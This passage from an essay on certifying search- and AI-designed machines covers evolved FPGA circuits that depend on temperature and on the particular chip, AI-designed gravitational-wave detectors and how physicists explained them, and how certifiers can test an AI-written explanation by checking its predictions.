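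Clamping showed which cells the tone circuit needed, but only warming it with a light bulb and cooling it by opening the windows showed that it needed a certain temperature. A manufacturer's investigation is therefore incomplete if it reports only the effects of removing parts or only the effects of changing conditions.

### Evolving circuits that work on other chips

A search can exploit whatever stays constant during testing, so the designer can vary more of the conditions. Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. The chips could work in parallel, so the search would take no longer. He admitted that success was uncertain because no search could cover every combination of conditions. For example, if each chip were kept at one temperature, the search might never test a circuit on the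 slowest chip at the highest temperature.

According to Whitley and colleagues, Thompson created such an arrangement and named it the Evolvatron. He and Layzell pursued the problem in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). The Bell Labs oscillators had the same weakness as the tone circuit. Their frequencies changed with temperature and with the piece of silicon, so the sensitivity is unlikely to have been a quirk of one laboratory.

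In *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery*, Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2004) at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied circuits that recover when heat disrupts them. This could be valuable on a spacecraft that no engineer can reach. But it makes certification harder, because a circuit that recovers by adopting a new configuration is no longer the one the certifier approved.

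Experiments like Thompson's became difficult for about two decades because the maker of his chip discontinued it and manufacturers kept secret how the bits of newer chips controlled their cells. Engineers eventually worked this out for the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern chip, and Whitley and colleagues used that chip to evolve an oscillator that gave roughly one pulse per millisecond.

They also laid out a conventional oscillator by hand and loaded it onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6 per cent. They then loaded their evolved oscillator onto three chips that the search had not used. Two produced no output, and the third oscillated at about 30 kHz, some thirty times too fast. The slight differences between chips affected the evolved circuit far more than the conventional one.

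Temperature also had a large effect. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. At 7 °C the circuit produced nothing for several minutes, until it had warmed up. It worked normally again once it returned to its usual temperature, so an inspector who examined it then would have found nothing wrong.

Another team has since repeated the tone experiment. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reports a new tone discriminator on the iCE40, which makes it harder to dismiss the original as an accident of one unusual chip. The open-source project BitstreamEvolution now lets anybody with an iCE40 and a cheap microcontroller try similar experiments.

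Some designers want circuits to depend on a particular chip. Tiny Tapeout's *ORCA* describes a chip that evolves its own circuits by flipping one of 132 bits at a time. Once a circuit gives correct answers, the search goes on to make it faster by exploiting the quirks of that piece of silicon. Every copy of the chip could end up with a different circuit, so a certifier would have to examine each one separately or rely on a check that every new circuit must pass before use.

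### Detectors that physicists could partly explain

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space that arise when, for example, two black holes collide. The LIGO observatories detect them by sending laser light along two four-kilometre arms and comparing the light that returns. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a program to search for better arrangements of lasers and mirrors (*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, 2023; final version in *Physical Review X*, 2025).

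The program starts with a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors. It can adjust every mirror from almost perfectly reflective to fully transparent. Making a mirror fully transparent is equivalent to removing it, so the program can add or remove parts by adjusting continuous settings. It ran a thousand searches in parallel, each following the slope of the score towards better designs. The work took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 170 years on a single processor.

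Krenn and colleagues compared the results with Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's present detectors, after tuning Voyager's settings for each task. The largest improvements in sensitivity ranged from 2.2 to 5.3 times, depending on the kind of signal. The average improvements, which are more informative, were 1.6 times for supernovae and 4.1 times for the aftermath of neutron-star mergers. A detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can detect signals from 4.1 times as far away, so it covers about 69 times (4.1³) as much space. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a page from Adhikari's group, gives a gain in volume closer to 50 times.

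Adhikari gave a much smaller figure in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. He estimated that LIGO would have been 10 or 15 per cent more sensitive all along if its builders had known what the program found. His estimate is for improving an existing observatory, whereas the larger numbers are for complete new designs. Nobody has built one of these designs, so the larger numbers all come from simulation.

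The paper's text refers to 50 superior designs, although its breakdown adds up to 59, and it explains three of them in detail. In 2025, *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, reported that many of the program's techniques were still "completely alien" to the researchers. The two years of work it mentions were spent developing and running the program. Adhikari told Quanta that it took months to understand what one design was doing.

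### How the physicists did it

The physicists first had a computer simplify each design. It set one mirror at a time to its maximum or minimum transparency, and kept the change if the sensitivity barely fell. This stage removed most of the lasers. The physicists then replaced complicated groups of parts with simpler equivalents, such as a single mirror in place of two that only delayed the light. Finally, they tuned the settings again.

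The researchers recognised some of the remaining parts. In the broadband design, the light passes through an extra cavity three kilometres long before it reaches the detector. Light pushes on mirrors, so random changes in its brightness move them and disturb the measurement. The cavity adjusts the light so that much of this disturbance cancels out. Quanta reports that Russian physicists had identified the probable principle decades earlier, but that nobody had pursued it experimentally.

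The physicists tested parts of this account in the simulator. If the disturbance cancels, changes in brightness should hardly affect the reading, and in the simulation they hardly did. The physicists also noticed that a little light leaks from the cavity back into the arms. Sealing the leak lowered sensitivity at 30 Hz by a factor of 1.4, so the leak is part of how the design works.

In the supernova design, light bounces between mirrors that weigh only ten grams. To investigate how the design works, the physicists gave every mirror infinite mass in the simulator, so that light could no longer move any of them. The signal became about a thousand times weaker, while the noise changed much less, so the moving mirrors must amplify the signal. No laboratory could do this experiment, which is one reason a machine whose behavior can be calculated is so much easier to investigate than the tone circuit.

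The physicists also found that the simplified designs with very short cavities had unacceptable thermal noise, which is random motion caused by heat in the mirrors' coatings. They searched again with a minimum path of five metres. Other problems may remain, since Caltech Experimental Gravity lists effects that the noise model still omits, such as noise from keeping the mirrors aligned. Some reflectivities would also have to be accurate to about 0.1 per cent.

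The physicists simplified the layout of the neutron-star design, accepting half the sensitivity. Their explanation applies to the simplified detector, and the original may also rely on unidentified tricks. A manufacturer who simplifies a machine to explain it should submit the simplified version for approval.

Design programs are getting faster. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a surrogate model for detectors. Within hours, a search using the model found better designs than an ordinary optimiser reached in five days. This widens the gap between how fast machines can be designed and how fast they can be explained.

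### Explanations written by AI

A program might also write the explanations, since AI systems already propose and test explanations in physics. *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models* (2025) describes an agent that experiments on physical systems and proposes models of them. *Discovery of Interpretable Surrogates via Agentic AI* (2026) applies AI agents to gravitational waves and looks for approximations that people can read.

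*End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform* (2026) describes a more ambitious example. Its system, Qiushi Engine, proposed a previously unreported way for light signals to interact and then confirmed it by experiment. The project used 3,242 calls to a language model and produced 163 research notes. These programs studied physics in general, and explaining a machine that another program designed may be harder or easier.

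*Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Its agent analysed data from three earlier experiments on light-emitting defects in crystals. It rejected some attractive but physically impossible models and measured how much each effect contributed. For one experiment, however, it reported that the data did not support spectral diffusion, a random drift in the colour of the emitted light. The human researchers considered this drift a likely cause of the disorder they saw.

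An error like that would be especially dangerous in an approval file, because nobody tests an effect that the explanation has wrongly ruled out. Wrongly including an effect only wastes time on a test. A certifier who reads that temperature doesn't affect a machine should ask to see the machine run both hot and cold.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises the possibility that some AI discoveries will use mathematics that programs can share with each other but cannot explain to people, in which case trying to understand them might only slow progress. It also points out that unexplained predictions are harder to verify and to disprove. The second point matters more for certification. An explanation that only another program can follow may still be useful, but only if it produces predictions that a person can check.

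### Checking an explanation

A certifier can check an explanation without trusting whoever wrote it, by testing its predictions about changes to the machine. For example, an AI system might claim to explain the pixelated combiner of Zhou and colleagues. The certifier could pick 60 pairs of pixels at random and ask the system whether flipping each pair would ruin the amplifier. The system must answer before anyone runs the simulations, which take about 24 minutes. If all 60 answers are right, the rule of three puts the system's error rate for such changes below about 5 per cent.

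That result might still mean very little. If only 2 per cent of pairs do any harm, a system that always answers "harmless" has a 30 per cent chance of getting all 60 right. The certifier should therefore include plenty of pairs that are harmful according to the explanation, and compare the explanation's score with that of a simple guess. He should also choose the pairs himself, because whoever wrote the explanation will naturally prefer cases that it handles well.

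A harder test of an explanation is to build something from it. Thompson and Layzell's rebuilt circuit failed this test. The simplified detectors passed a similar one, though only in a simulator.

Krenn's group went further with a smaller experiment, which Quanta Magazine describes. A program had designed a way to entangle particles of light that share no past, so that measuring one appears to fix the result for the other. Krenn was convinced that the unfamiliar design was wrong, but his team's separate mathematical analysis confirmed that it should work. In December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported building the experiment, and it worked. A program produced the design, Krenn's team analyzed it, and a different team built the hardware. A certifier should want the same separation when one AI system designs a machine and another explains it.

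### What to investigate first

When time is short, investigators should first test whatever stayed constant during the search but will vary in use, starting with the conditions under which a failure would do the most harm. This would have meant testing the tone circuit with a light bulb, an open window and a second chip, and the hospital's pump controller with a different tube.

If time remains, investigators should find out what the machine carries over from one moment to the next and whether anything resets it, since this determines how well a short test can predict its behavior over years of use. They can leave the full operating principle until later, because it usually takes the longest to find, and two capable people never found all of it in the tone circuit.

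The same rule applies to the engine bracket, although it has no electronics to reset. If the search assumed flawless metal, that condition stayed constant, but real brackets will have small flaws. An engineer can simulate a tiny crack at each of several hundred points on the bracket and calculate how fast it would grow under normal loads. Inspectors should check the points where it grows fastest, even if nobody ever explains the bracket's shape.
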